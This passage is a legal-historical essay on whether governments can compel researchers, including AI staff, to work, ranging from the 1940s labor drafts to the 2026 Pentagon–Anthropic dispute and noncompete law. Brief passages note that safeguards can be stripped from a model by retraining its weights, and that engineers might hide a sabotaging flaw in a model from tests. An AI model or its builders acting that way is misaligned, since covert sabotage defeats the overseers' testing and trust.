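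A job freeze looks more practical, because it does not need a draft and could cover researchers of any age, sex or nationality. It would be easier to enforce than in 1943, since only a handful of companies train the largest models. The government could require its contractors to agree not to hire anyone the project had not released. Companies that made such a deal among themselves would risk breaking antitrust law, but the Defense Production Act gives them a defense if they act under a voluntary agreement approved by the government. But the act would not let the president repeat the April 1943 order, because it does not authorize wage controls without the consent of Congress.

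Such a freeze might still not keep researchers at work. Few copper miners in 1942 could afford to go without pay until a freeze stopped applying to them, but a researcher with ten million dollars could take a year off. Some of the methods she knew might be out of date by the time she returned. The freeze could therefore help keep her knowledge from a rival, but it would not give the government her labor during that year.

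## The national service bills of 1944–45 and the strikes of 1946

A job freeze could keep workers from changing employers, but it could not make them work. In 1944 and again in 1945, President Roosevelt asked Congress for that power through a national service law. This was the name then used for a law imposing civilian conscription, which is a legal duty to take or keep a civilian job that the state assigns. In 1946 President Truman asked for the power to draft strikers into the army. The House of Representatives passed bills for Roosevelt's second request and for Truman's, the closest the United States has come to a general power to order civilians to work, but the Senate stopped both.

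### Roosevelt's first request

Two Republicans, Senator Warren Austin of Vermont and Representative James Wadsworth of New York, had introduced the most ambitious plan in early 1943. Their bill covered men from 18 to 65 and women from 18 to 50. Time reported that it called for draft boards to register 32 million women. If an essential industry ran short of workers, the government would first ask for volunteers. If too few came forward, it could assign people to the jobs, with legal penalties for those who refused.

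The bill made little progress until January 11, 1944, when Roosevelt asked Congress for a law that would prevent strikes and make nearly every able-bodied adult available for essential work. He said he had hesitated for three years but was now convinced the law was necessary. He would not recommend it unless Congress also taxed fairly, held down the cost of living and prevented excessive war profits.

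Supporters argued mainly that sacrifice should be equal. Since the government was already sending some citizens to fight, they thought it fair to tell others where to work. Roosevelt also cited Britain and three other allied democracies that had such laws. He said their experience showed that governments seldom needed to use force once everyone had a legal duty to serve.

Unions and employers both opposed the idea. A week after Roosevelt's speech, the chairman of the House Military Affairs Committee, Andrew May of Kentucky, announced that the committee had postponed the legislation indefinitely, according to the Evening Post's *National Service* (1944).

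Timing also hurt the proposal. According to a history of the war effort on ibiblio, Congress would not seriously consider national service in 1941 and 1942 because labor was not yet short. By the time labor was short, many people thought the worst of the war had passed. A bill to conscript AI researchers could face the same problem. Few members of Congress would vote for it while American laboratories led the field, and a law passed after a rival caught up might come too late to help.

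### The House votes for compulsion

In December 1944 a German counteroffensive ended hopes of an early victory in Europe, and military leaders warned of shortages. Roosevelt again asked for a full national service law, but this time he was willing to start with a narrower one. In *Letter on National Service Legislation*, Roosevelt (1945) urged May's committee to act on the four million men classed IV-F, whom draft boards had found unfit for military service. He supported a bill covering draft registrants between 18 and 45, although he admitted it was "not a complete national service law". He thought the prospect of a law had already moved more people into war jobs in the previous two weeks.

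The bill that reached the House floor became known as the May-Bailey bill, after May and Senator Josiah Bailey of North Carolina. It would let the government order men up to age 45 into war production, farming or other essential work. Men who refused could be fined or jailed. Those who went would earn ordinary industrial wages, and the government would pay for their travel.

According to the Congressional Record (1945) for February 1, the under secretaries of war and the navy testified for the bill, as did the head of the War Production Board, which directed industrial output. The president of the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a representative of the American Federation of Labor and the chairman of the National Association of Manufacturers testified against it. They feared that compulsion would reduce production. One congressman pointed out that military production had risen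 12% in 1944 without compulsion.

Edward Rees of Kansas had a different explanation for the new recruits in war plants. He thought people had taken the jobs because the government had finally told them that munitions were running short, and that they would respond again if officials kept telling the truth. Neither he nor Roosevelt had much evidence for his explanation, since the warnings and the threat of a law had come at about the same time.

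Rees also objected to a section that gave drafted workers the same relief from debts, rent and taxes that soldiers received. Francis Case of South Dakota, who planned to vote for the bill, agreed with him. That day's newspapers described the rescue of 513 starving prisoners of war in the Philippines, and Case did not want to tell such men that Congress had given equal benefits to workers on full pay. John Sparkman of Alabama answered that a man rushed by the government into a new job might be unable to keep up his payments, and that a judge would have to find this before granting relief. The House kept the section.

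The House argued longer about union membership. Many war plants required workers to join a union, and Ross Rizley of Oklahoma wanted the bill to state that nobody could be jailed for refusing to join. Robert Ramspeck of Georgia replied that a man complied with the law as soon as he presented himself for work, whether or not he then joined. The House rejected Rizley's amendment, 185 to 64.

A similar problem could arise if Congress ordered researchers to work at a private AI laboratory. The company might refuse to admit anyone who would not sign its secrecy agreement or its noncompete agreement, which would bar them from working for a competitor for a time after leaving. By Ramspeck's reasoning, a researcher who reported for work and declined to sign would have obeyed the order. The law would need to say so clearly, because she could otherwise have to choose between prison and signing a private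 contract that would still bind her after her service ended.

The House refused by 230 votes to 183 to send the bill back to committee, then passed it by 246 to 167.

### The Senate chooses a weaker bill

After hearing protests from the main union federations, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and farmers' groups, the Senate Military Affairs Committee set aside the May-Bailey bill and took up one from Harley Kilgore of West Virginia, whose voters included many coal miners. Labor and management both supported Kilgore's bill. Time magazine wrote that it gave nobody the authority the crisis required.

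The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, appealed to soldiers' families. The country had compelled its young men to risk their lives, he said, but "we have never by law organized our workers". The public may have agreed with him. In a Gallup poll that Time cited, 53% favored a labor draft and 39% preferred voluntary methods.

Kilgore's bill would have given the War Manpower Commission a statute to support the hiring controls it already ran under executive orders. It penalized employers who willfully broke the commission's rules, but it could also harm workers, as Kerry (1945) argued in *The Militant*, a Trotskyist newspaper. He called it "work-or-starve" because a man whom no employer may hire has to take the job that officials offer him or live without wages. *The Militant* was partisan, but Kerry's criticism would also apply to a modern job freeze, at least for researchers without savings.

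The Senate passed its bill in early March. A newspaper editorial that a senator placed in the Congressional Record (1945) on March 12 dismissed it as "milk-and-water". Members of both houses then negotiated a compromise that restored penalties for workers. The Senate rejected the compromise 46 to 29 on April 3, five weeks before Germany surrendered.

### No ruling on the Constitution

None of these bills became law, so no court decided whether the Thirteenth Amendment allowed civilian conscription. Members of Congress argued about it in more general terms. Opponents called the May-Bailey bill a "slave labor" bill. Rizley, who voted for it, answered that only the extreme demands of a global war could justify even considering it.

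In court, supporters could have cited Judge Sibley's remark about total war in *Heflin v. Sanford*. But Heflin's civilian work replaced military service he owed, whereas the IV-F men owed none because the army did not want them. This difference would have been a strong legal argument. Rees raised it as a matter of fairness, complaining that the House was about to regiment men who had never refused to fight.

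The section on debts would have helped the government only a little, because it treated the assigned job as military service solely to decide who qualified for relief. A court that judged laws by their effect, as Justice Hughes did in *Bailey*, would have seen civilians working in civilian plants for civilian pay.

### Strikes against the government

Congress had already given the president a narrower power over labor. The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, also called the Smith-Connally Act, let him seize a mine or factory if a strike threatened war production. The Senate approved the final text 55 to 22, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 78th Congress*, and Congress then overrode Roosevelt's veto.

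The act made it a crime to encourage a strike at a facility under government control, as the Harrisburg Telegraph explained in 1946. It did not punish workers merely for stopping work. Under the act, a union leader could therefore go to prison for calling a strike at a seized mine, but miners faced no penalty just for joining it.

Large strikes followed the end of the war. At their peak, nearly 550 strikes involving about 1.4 million people were under way at once, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. In May 1946 Truman seized the railroads to prevent a strike, but two of the twenty rail unions walked out anyway, and on May 25 he addressed Congress.

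In the speech, which the Truman Library (1946) reproduces, Truman argued that the takeover had changed the nature of the dispute. The men were no longer striking against private companies but "against their own Government". He proposed temporary measures for seized industries in which he had declared an emergency:

- Courts could order union leaders not to encourage a strike, and punish them for contempt if they disobeyed.
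- Workers who kept striking without good cause would lose their seniority.
- Employers and union leaders who broke the law would face criminal penalties.
- The president could draft into the armed forces "all workers who are on strike against their Government".

Just after Truman read out the last proposal, the secretary of the Senate handed him a note saying that the railroad unions had settled. The House passed his bill that evening anyway, by 306 votes to 13.

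Some days later, the Senate voted 70 to 13 to remove the power to draft strikers and sent the rest of the bill back to the House, where it stalled in the Rules Committee, according to Papers Past's *Great Handicaps*. The National WWII Museum's *Wages and Working Conditions* reports that the Senate defeated the bill, but that is true only of its most famous clause, the power to draft strikers.

Truman's proposal to draft strikers would have been hard to defend as a way to raise an army, because it selected people for having stopped work and would have made them soldiers mainly so that they could be ordered back to it. The wartime "job-jumping" rule had done something similar, but only to men already subject to the draft. Truman's proposal had no upper age limit, so it could have put a 60-year-old locomotive engineer into uniform. The engineer could have argued that his induction was a sham,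 and an AI researcher could argue the same if Congress made her a soldier on the day she walked out.

Truman also threatened to have the army run the trains, and soldiers with railroad experience could have kept some of them moving. The army has no comparable reserve of people who could take over training a frontier model.

### Who employed the coal miners?

Truman had also seized most of the country's soft-coal mines that May. The government kept the private managers in place but negotiated new terms directly with John L. Lewis, the president of the United Mine Workers. On May 29, Julius Krug, the secretary of the interior, signed an agreement that gave the miners higher wages, a new safety code and a welfare fund. The mine owners had fought many of these terms.

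In the fall Lewis demanded new negotiations. When the government refused to reopen the contract, he announced that the contract would end at midnight on November 20. Miners had a policy of not working without a contract, so this amounted to a call to strike. On November 18 a federal judge, without first hearing from the union, ordered it and Lewis to stop encouraging a walkout. Lewis did not withdraw the notice, and by the deadline most of the country's soft-coal production had stopped. The judge found Lewis and the union in contempt and fined Lewis $10,000 and the union $3.5 million.

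The union's main defense was the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932, which bars federal courts from issuing injunctions in most labor disputes. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, enforced by fines or jail for contempt. If the miners still worked for private companies, the order was probably unlawful.

In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the government. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that Congress had meant the act for disputes between private parties and had not taken away the government's power to seek injunctions against its own employees. He counted the miners as government employees because the government had taken actual possession of the mines, had ultimate control of the managers and had replaced the owners in bargaining over pay and conditions. He gave little weight to the fact that the companies still paid taxes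 on the mines and could be sued, or that under the government's own regulations it took neither the profits nor the losses.

Vinson quoted Lewis's own letter, which had made the argument easier. In it, Lewis refused to deal with the owners and wrote that his 400,000 members "now serve the Government of the United States".

Vinson decided only that the government was the miners' employer for the purposes of the case. A court might therefore bar a researcher at a seized AI laboratory from striking by injunction, even if the researcher did not gain ordinary civil service rights, such as the right under federal rules to resign at any time.

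Vinson gave a second reason for upholding punishment, which could matter more to the researcher. Even if the Norris-LaGuardia Act had applied, the judge was entitled to keep things as they were while he decided whether it applied. Vinson wrote that people under a court order must obey it until a court lifts it, and that those who rely on their own view of the law act "at their peril". He made an exception for cases where the court's claim to jurisdiction is frivolous.

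The Court upheld Lewis's fine and cut the union's to $700,000, on condition that the union complied with the judge's order. EBSCO's *United States v. United Mine Workers* gives the vote as 7–2, but only five justices agreed that the 1932 act left the government free to seek the injunction. Justice Jackson, who had defended the right to change employers in *Pollock*, was among the four who disagreed, but he voted to uphold punishment because Lewis and the union had disobeyed a court.

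### Walking out and quitting

The government had sued the union and its president. It did not ask the judge to order any individual miner to work, and the ruling does not show that the judge could have done so.

Congress wrote a similar distinction into the Taft-Hartley Act, which it passed over Truman's veto a few months after the ruling. The act lets the president ask a federal court to stop a strike for up to 80 days if the strike affects a substantial part of an industry and endangers national health or safety. But section 502 provides that nothing in the act makes "the quitting of his labor by an individual employee an illegal act". It also forbids courts to use the act to order an individual employee to work without his consent.

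Strikers stop work to obtain something but still claim their jobs and expect to return, whereas a person who resigns gives up the job and any claim on the employer. People can combine the two by threatening to resign together unless the employer gives in.

Courts have seldom ruled on such threats. In *Board of Education v. New Jersey Education Association* (1968), teachers had resigned together during a dispute with a school board. New Jersey's highest court accepted that any one of them could resign. But it held that public employees could not agree to act together to stop a government agency from functioning, and it treated what the teachers had done as an illegal strike.

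Jackson's opinion in *Automobile Workers v. Wisconsin Board* (1949) gives the other side more support. The Supreme Court let Wisconsin forbid a union's campaign of surprise work stoppages, and Jackson rejected the union's Thirteenth Amendment claim. He noted that the state had not made it a crime to abandon work "individually" or "collectively", and that any employee could still leave for good. This passage would help workers challenge a statute that punished them for permanently leaving together, although the Court did not have to decide whether such a statute would be constitutional.

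### A seized laboratory whose staff threaten to leave

AI researchers have already made this kind of threat. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and restored Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman returned within days, and the staff stayed. OpenAI was a private company, and the letter broke no law.

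Suppose instead that the government had seized the laboratory, kept its managers and set the staff's pay and conditions itself. Forty senior researchers object to training a model for weapons targeting. If they stop work until the project drops the model, but don't resign, they are on strike. Under *United Mine Workers*, a court could order the organizers to call off the strike and fine or jail them if they refused. It could probably also order the other researchers not to strike, as long as they remained free to resign.

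The law would be harsher if Congress had made the forty researchers regular federal employees. Striking against the United States is a crime, and strikers may not hold federal jobs. In 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers for striking. Dismissal would be of little use against researchers the project could not replace, because it would complete the loss the government was trying to prevent.

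If the forty signed a letter promising to resign on Friday unless the project gave way, a judge would probably treat it as a form of strike, because they would be making a joint demand and would stay if they won. The judge could order the organizers to withdraw the letter and stop collecting signatures. That order would restrict the organizers' speech, so they could also challenge it under the First Amendment.

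If one of the forty would leave whatever the project does, and she resigns without making demands and takes a teaching job, an order against the strike should not stop her, even if she signed the letter. The government might argue that she is still carrying out the group's plan, especially if others leave the same day. A judge would look for evidence of this, such as shared drafts or a promise to return together. The government's argument becomes weaker the longer she stays away.

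She should still read the order before leaving. If it forbids her by name to stop work, she would be safer appealing immediately or asking the court to change it than disobeying it and raising the Thirteenth Amendment later. Lewis and his union did not challenge their order in the roughly two and a half days between receiving it and the strike deadline.

An injunction would therefore help the government most against researchers who want to stay and bargain. It could break up their campaign and give the project some weeks to negotiate. But if all forty had really decided to leave, the court could only forbid them to act together, and they could still resign one at a time. Section 502 is a statute, so Congress could repeal it, but a law that punished each researcher for quitting would still have to be consistent with *Bailey* and *Pollock*.

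## Orders to a company whose engineers must do the work: Apple in 2016, Anthropic in 2026

The government can use a company's engineers without seizing the company, by ordering it to produce something and leaving its managers to assign the engineers. The FBI tried this with Apple in 2016, and the Pentagon threatened to do it to Anthropic in 2026. Both companies refused, and both times the government changed course before an appeals court could decide whether it had the power to compel them.

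### Two to four weeks of work

In December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered his work iPhone but did not risk guessing the passcode, because the phone might erase its data after ten wrong tries. On February 16, 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to write software that would switch off this protection and let the FBI try passcodes by computer.

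An Apple manager estimated in a sworn statement that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. Prosecutors called this a small burden for a company with about 100,000 employees. Apple objected less to the time required than to the software itself, fearing that criminals and other governments would want to use it on other phones.

Pym relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to carry out their other powers. The leading precedent was *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), in which the FBI, investigating gambling, wanted to record the numbers dialed from two telephones. The Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the telephone company to help. It warned that judges may not impose "unreasonable burdens" on outsiders but found this burden slight. The company was a regulated utility, it already used such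 recording devices in its own business, and the FBI would pay it. Apple, by contrast, would have had to create something it had never made and did not want to exist.

Two weeks after Pym's order, James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, refused a similar request about a drug dealer's iPhone. Congress had debated how far companies should have to help investigators but had never required Apple to give this kind of help, so he would not use a gap-filling statute to require it. The Brooklyn phone ran older software that Apple could bypass with methods it already had. Orenstein's ruling did not bind Pym, but if he was right, an order to write new software was even harder to defend.

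### What if the engineers had quit?

In March 2016 The New York Times reported, based on interviews with more than half a dozen current and former employees, that some Apple engineers might refuse to write the software, or resign, if the company lost. Joseph DeMarco, a former prosecutor who had filed a brief supporting the government, told the paper that if every capable engineer quit, and Apple could prove it, the company could not comply and would not have to. He thought both conditions were unlikely. His answer fits the ordinary law of contempt, which excuses people who cannot obey an order unless they deliberately made themselves unable to.

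In a footnote to one of their briefs, the prosecutors suggested that Apple could instead hand over its source code and the electronic signature that iPhones require before they run new software. The FBI would then do the work itself. A government that wanted an AI model without its safeguards could similarly demand the weights and have its own staff retrain them. Removing safeguards from a finished model takes far less skill than building the next one, so the government might hardly need the original researchers for this purpose.

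The day before the hearing, the government asked Pym to postpone it. A week later it reported that it had opened the phone with outside help and no longer needed the order. In 2021 The Washington Post identified the helper as Azimuth, an Australian security firm that did the work voluntarily and was paid by the FBI.

### The ultimatum to Anthropic

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024 under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons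 and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would cut it off from government work and designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

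### New terms or a new model

Hegseth did not specify what a Defense Production Act order would require. Rozenshtein (2026) distinguished two possible demands in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. The Pentagon might want the existing model without the contractual restrictions, or it might want Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the model's own safeguards.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy by technical means or see how the Pentagon used the model. Dropping the policy would therefore have required a signature and almost no engineering. Changing the model itself would require Anthropic's researchers, because the company cannot patch a deployed Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement.

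The act gives the president two relevant powers. The priorities power lets him put the government's orders ahead of a company's other business and make the company accept them. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software. The allocation power lets him distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defense. The government used it to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War but has rarely used it since, so courts have had few chances to define its limits.

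Rozenshtein thought the broad allocation power arguably favored the government if it demanded new contract terms. The government could say that it wanted the same model under a different contract. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of the service and that it sold no unrestricted Claude to anyone.

The government would have more trouble with a retraining order. Under a Commerce Department regulation, 15 CFR 700.13(c), a company may normally reject a priority order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". A Claude trained to new specifications looks like such an item. But the regulation gives weak protection, because the department can direct the company to accept the order anyway. The major questions doctrine would protect Anthropic better. Under that doctrine, courts expect Congress to speak clearly before they let the executive exercise vast powers,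 and the act does not clearly require a company to invent new products.

The government's best reply is that the act defines services to include the development of critical technology. On that reading, Congress did authorize orders for development work, and retraining a model is development. The argument has some force because the act exists to direct private industry and Orenstein's objection to the All Writs Act would not apply. But a company can have to provide development services without having to build whatever the government specifies, and Rozenshtein doubted that courts would read the definition that broadly.

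These powers may also lapse soon. They were due to expire on September 30, 2026, but a stopgap funding law extended them to December 11, in a clause printed in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The House cleared the bill on September 1, and it became law the next day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. As of December 5, Congress had less than a week to extend the act again.

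### "Other than contracts of employment"

The priorities power, in section 4511(a) of Title 50 of the US Code, covers contracts and orders "other than contracts of employment". The president can therefore use it to put the Pentagon ahead of Anthropic's other customers, but not to make a researcher accept a government job or put one ahead of her current job.

An order would bind the company. An engineer's manager could assign her to the retraining and dismiss her if she refused, as with any other assignment. She could also resign, and the act contains no penalty for resigning.

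A government lawyer might point out that the exclusion appears only in the priorities clause. The allocation clause covers "services", which the act defines as "any effort" needed for certain purposes, including the development of critical technology. Read literally, this might let the president allocate a particular engineer's efforts.

The history of the act counts against that reading. Truman signed it on September 8, 1950. When Congress wanted to conscript specialists, it did so in a separate law, the doctor draft, which Truman signed the next day. The act's original allocation clause covered only materials and facilities. Congress later added "services," and adding one word would have been a strange way to create a civilian draft. Judges also prefer interpretations that avoid constitutional doubt, and a power to assign civilians to jobs would raise a serious Thirteenth Amendment problem.

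The exclusion may protect consultants less well than employees. The act applies to any "person", which includes individuals. A freelance researcher who sells her services to several laboratories has no contract of employment, so the president might try to make her accept a government contract and put it ahead of her other clients' work. She would then have to rely on the Thirteenth Amendment.

Suppose the government ordered a company to deliver a retrained model by June 1, and 12 of the 30 people who could do the work resigned in April. The Commerce Department's rules would require the company to report the delay, explain it and propose a new date. The act punishes only willful violations, with up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. A company that had offered bonuses and tried to hire replacements would have a good defense, but executives who had quietly encouraged the 12 to leave would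 not.

### Compelled code as compelled speech

Apple argued that Pym's order also violated the First Amendment, because courts have treated computer code as speech and the government may not normally make people express views they reject. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, added that Apple would have to sign the software electronically and so vouch for code it considered dangerous. Prosecutors answered that the software was a tool and conveyed no message to the public. The government withdrew its request before Pym ruled on the question.

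The case law supports both sides. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban was aimed at what the program did. Apple's passcode software would have been similar. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), however, the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a website designer create wedding sites whose message she opposed.

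Anthropic could rely more on the second case than Apple could. Training affects how Claude answers questions about surveillance and killing, so an order to change the training might force the company to produce opinions it rejects. Rozenshtein called the question unsettled. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic choices about content are expression, but several justices questioned how broadly that applies. The argument is much weaker for a model that only identifies targets in drone footage.

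The company would be the one to raise this objection. An engineer has no First Amendment claim against a private employer that gives her work she dislikes. She would do no better in a government laboratory, because the Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. Her claim would be strongest if the government ordered her by name to write the code.

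### What the Pentagon did instead

Hegseth never issued a Defense Production Act order. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them up to six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. Hegseth then announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

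These measures contradicted the threat that preceded them, since a company cannot easily be both essential to national defense and too dangerous to buy from. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California made this point when she ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond the procurement statute it relied on. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that she had underestimated the uncertainty the military faces when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

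Anthropic's brief (2026) to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, explained that the Pentagon had also designated the company under a second statute. The court ruled for the Pentagon, 2 to 1, on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from performing national security work. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

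Neither court ruled on whether the Defense Production Act could have compelled Anthropic to act. But Katsas's reasoning suggests why a retraining order would have been a poor choice. If the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would tamper with a model it sold willingly, the Pentagon could hardly trust one that the same engineers had retrained under protest. It could test the retrained model, but a skilled and hostile team might hide a flaw from the tests.

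A threat can work without a valid order. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth did not need to win in court if the risk of criminal penalties and a long lawsuit was enough to change the company's mind. Anthropic did not give in, though a smaller company might have. Other leading laboratories had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before the ultimatum, and xAI for classified work too, so their agreement is weak evidence of the threat's effect. But it gave the Pentagon alternatives to Anthropic, as Azimuth had given the FBI an alternative to Apple. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

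### What AI staff have said about military work

Some staff at those other laboratories disagreed with their employers. In late February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their leaders to keep the same two limits as Anthropic. In March, employees of both companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. They signed it in their personal capacities.

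Earlier protests by Google employees had mixed results. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. In 2024 about 200 employees of Google DeepMind asked the company to end its military contracts, without success. That year Google also fired about 50 people after sit-ins over a contract with the Israeli government, and in 2025 it dropped the weapons promise.

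A signature on a letter is weak evidence that someone will quit, since people risk much less by signing than by quitting. A few resignations would also do little to stop a company from carrying out a government order if it could reassign the work. The Apple software needed at most ten people, and Apple had many more who might have written it. Retraining a frontier model takes a larger team with rarer skills, which makes a walkout more damaging but also harder to organize. The government would probably respond by pressing the company to keep its employees, which the company would try to do through pay and contracts, as usual.

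## Injunctions, noncompete agreements and trade secret suits

When researchers leave for a competitor, their old company can sue them, the competitor or both. It could seek damages, but in a fast-moving race it would usually prefer an injunction. British and American judges have long refused to order anyone to perform a personal service contract, such as a promise to sing, act or do research. They are more willing to order a person not to do the same work for somebody else. These rules would initially apply to a nationalized project, although Congress could change some of them.

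### The singer who changed theaters

In November 1851 Johanna Wagner, a German opera singer, agreed to appear for three months at Her Majesty's Theatre in London, which Benjamin Lumley ran, and promised not to sing anywhere else during that time. Frederick Gye, who managed the rival theater at Covent Garden, then offered her more money. In April 1852 Lumley asked a court to restrain Wagner, her father and Gye, The Spectator reported.

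Wagner argued that keeping her out of Covent Garden would in effect force her to sing for Lumley, which no court could do directly. The Lord Chancellor, Lord St Leonards, agreed that he had no means of making her sing. He granted the injunction anyway, because she had also promised not to sing elsewhere and he could enforce that promise. The e-lawresources summary *Lumley v Wagner* says the order had the effect of forcing her to perform, but she sang for neither Lumley nor Covent Garden that season.

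Lumley also sued Gye for persuading her to break the contract. In 1853 three of the four judges ruled in Lumley's favor. The Spectator reported that the fourth objected that an artist hired for a specific work is not a "servant". A jury later found for Gye, but employers still use this kind of claim against competitors who hire their staff.

An English judge explained the difference between pressure and compulsion in 1936, when the actress Bette Davis left Warner Bros. to make a film in Britain. He barred her from acting for anyone else, reasoning that because she could still earn a living in other ways, the order might tempt her to return to the studio but would not force her to.

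These orders enforce a contract that has not yet expired. Most American AI staff work "at will", which means they can leave, or the company can dismiss them, at any time. To get Lumley's remedy, a project would have to sign its researchers for a fixed term.

### A railroad that tried to forbid resignations

In December 1893, court-appointed managers called receivers were running the bankrupt Northern Pacific Railroad and planned to cut wages on January 1. Some workers threatened to quit, and the receivers said that these men would also disable locomotives. A federal judge forbade sabotage but also forbade employees to quit in a way that would "cripple the property" or hinder the trains.

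The union leaders appealed. Justice John Marshall Harlan, who dissented three years later in the case of the *Arago* sailors, wrote the appeals court's opinion in *Arthur v. Oakes* (1894). He reasoned that the ban on quitting amounted to an order to keep working until the railroad could spare each man. Anyone under such an order, he wrote, "is in a condition of involuntary servitude", which the Constitution forbids. The court removed that part of the injunction.

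Harlan treated the worker's right to leave as the counterpart of the employer's right to dismiss him, with damages as the remedy if either broke a contract. He also quoted English judges who thought such orders impractical. One had said that a court can order something only if it "has to be done once for all", so that the judge can see that it is done. Research falls well short of that test, because a resentful researcher could propose dull experiments for a year and no judge could tell whether she was disobeying or had run out of good ideas.

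Harlan largely left in place the ban on conspiring to cripple the railroad. The Federal Reporter's summary of *Arthur et al. v. Oakes et al* distinguishes such a conspiracy from an orderly walkout over a pay cut, which was lawful even if it inconvenienced the public.

A government lawyer would point out that Harlan called the right to leave a railroad absolute "in the absence of legislation to the contrary", which suggests that Congress could limit it. But Harlan had just said that the Constitution forbids holding people to their work, and a statute authorizing orders to stay on the job would also have to be consistent with *Bailey*.

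California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, has put the rule into statute. Its courts may not order anyone to perform personal services, and they may issue a *Lumley* injunction only under a written contract that is for work of a special or "intellectual" character and guarantees minimum pay. The minimum starts at $9,000 for the first year, which an AI company could easily pay.

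California also limits such contracts to seven years. Warner Bros. suspended the actress Olivia de Havilland for refusing roles and tried to add the lost months to the end of her contract. In 1944 a state court ruled that the limit meant seven calendar years, which released her.

### One weekend in Wisconsin

In December 2021, seven of the eleven members of a radiology and cardiovascular team resigned from ThedaCare, a Wisconsin hospital group. One had received an offer of better pay and hours from a competitor, Ascension, and the other six then applied there. All seven were at-will employees, and Ascension said that ThedaCare had declined to make competitive counteroffers.

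ThedaCare sued Ascension on January 20, 2022, a few days before the seven were due to start. It warned that some trauma and stroke patients would die without timely care. Hubbard, a Harvard law student who wrote about the case for OnLabor, quotes ThedaCare as saying it might have to send trauma patients from more than 17 counties to Madison, Milwaukee or Green Bay.

The next day Judge Mark McGinnis ordered Ascension either to return a radiology technician and a nurse to ThedaCare or to hold off on hiring any of the seven until ThedaCare found replacements, WTAM (2022) reported. On Monday, January 24, after a fuller hearing, he lifted the order, so the seven could start work on Tuesday. Ascension's lawyers had argued that ThedaCare had known about the resignations for weeks and responded with a "frantic, last-minute lawsuit", according to WPR's *ThedaCare loses court fight to keep health care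 staff who resigned*.

McGinnis had not ordered any of the seven to work at ThedaCare. But they had given up one job and could not start the next, and the choice he gave Ascension treated two of them as workers one hospital could lend to another. That is uncomfortably close to what Harlan ruled out. The case also shows that a judge with a day to decide and a warning that people may die will sometimes block a job change first and examine the law afterward.

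A nationalized project could make a similar argument about national security. A federal temporary restraining order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. The project could use that time to make a counteroffer, but ThedaCare's experience suggests that the project would need a better legal claim than a staff shortage to get a longer order.

### Noncompete agreements

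Employers can have staff sign noncompete agreements in case they leave, but in California these agreements are nearly always void. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's highest court refused to make an exception for narrow or reasonable ones, and since 2024 a statute has made such agreements unenforceable regardless of where and when the employee signed. An important exception applies to people who sell a business, so a researcher who sells her start-up to a laboratory can validly promise not to compete with it for a time.

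Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma also ban most noncompetes, though Minnesota's ban covers only those signed since July 2023. New York courts enforce a noncompete if it goes no further than the employer's legitimate interests require and does not unduly harm the worker or the public. A 2025 Florida law lets employers bind many highly paid workers to noncompetes for up to four years.

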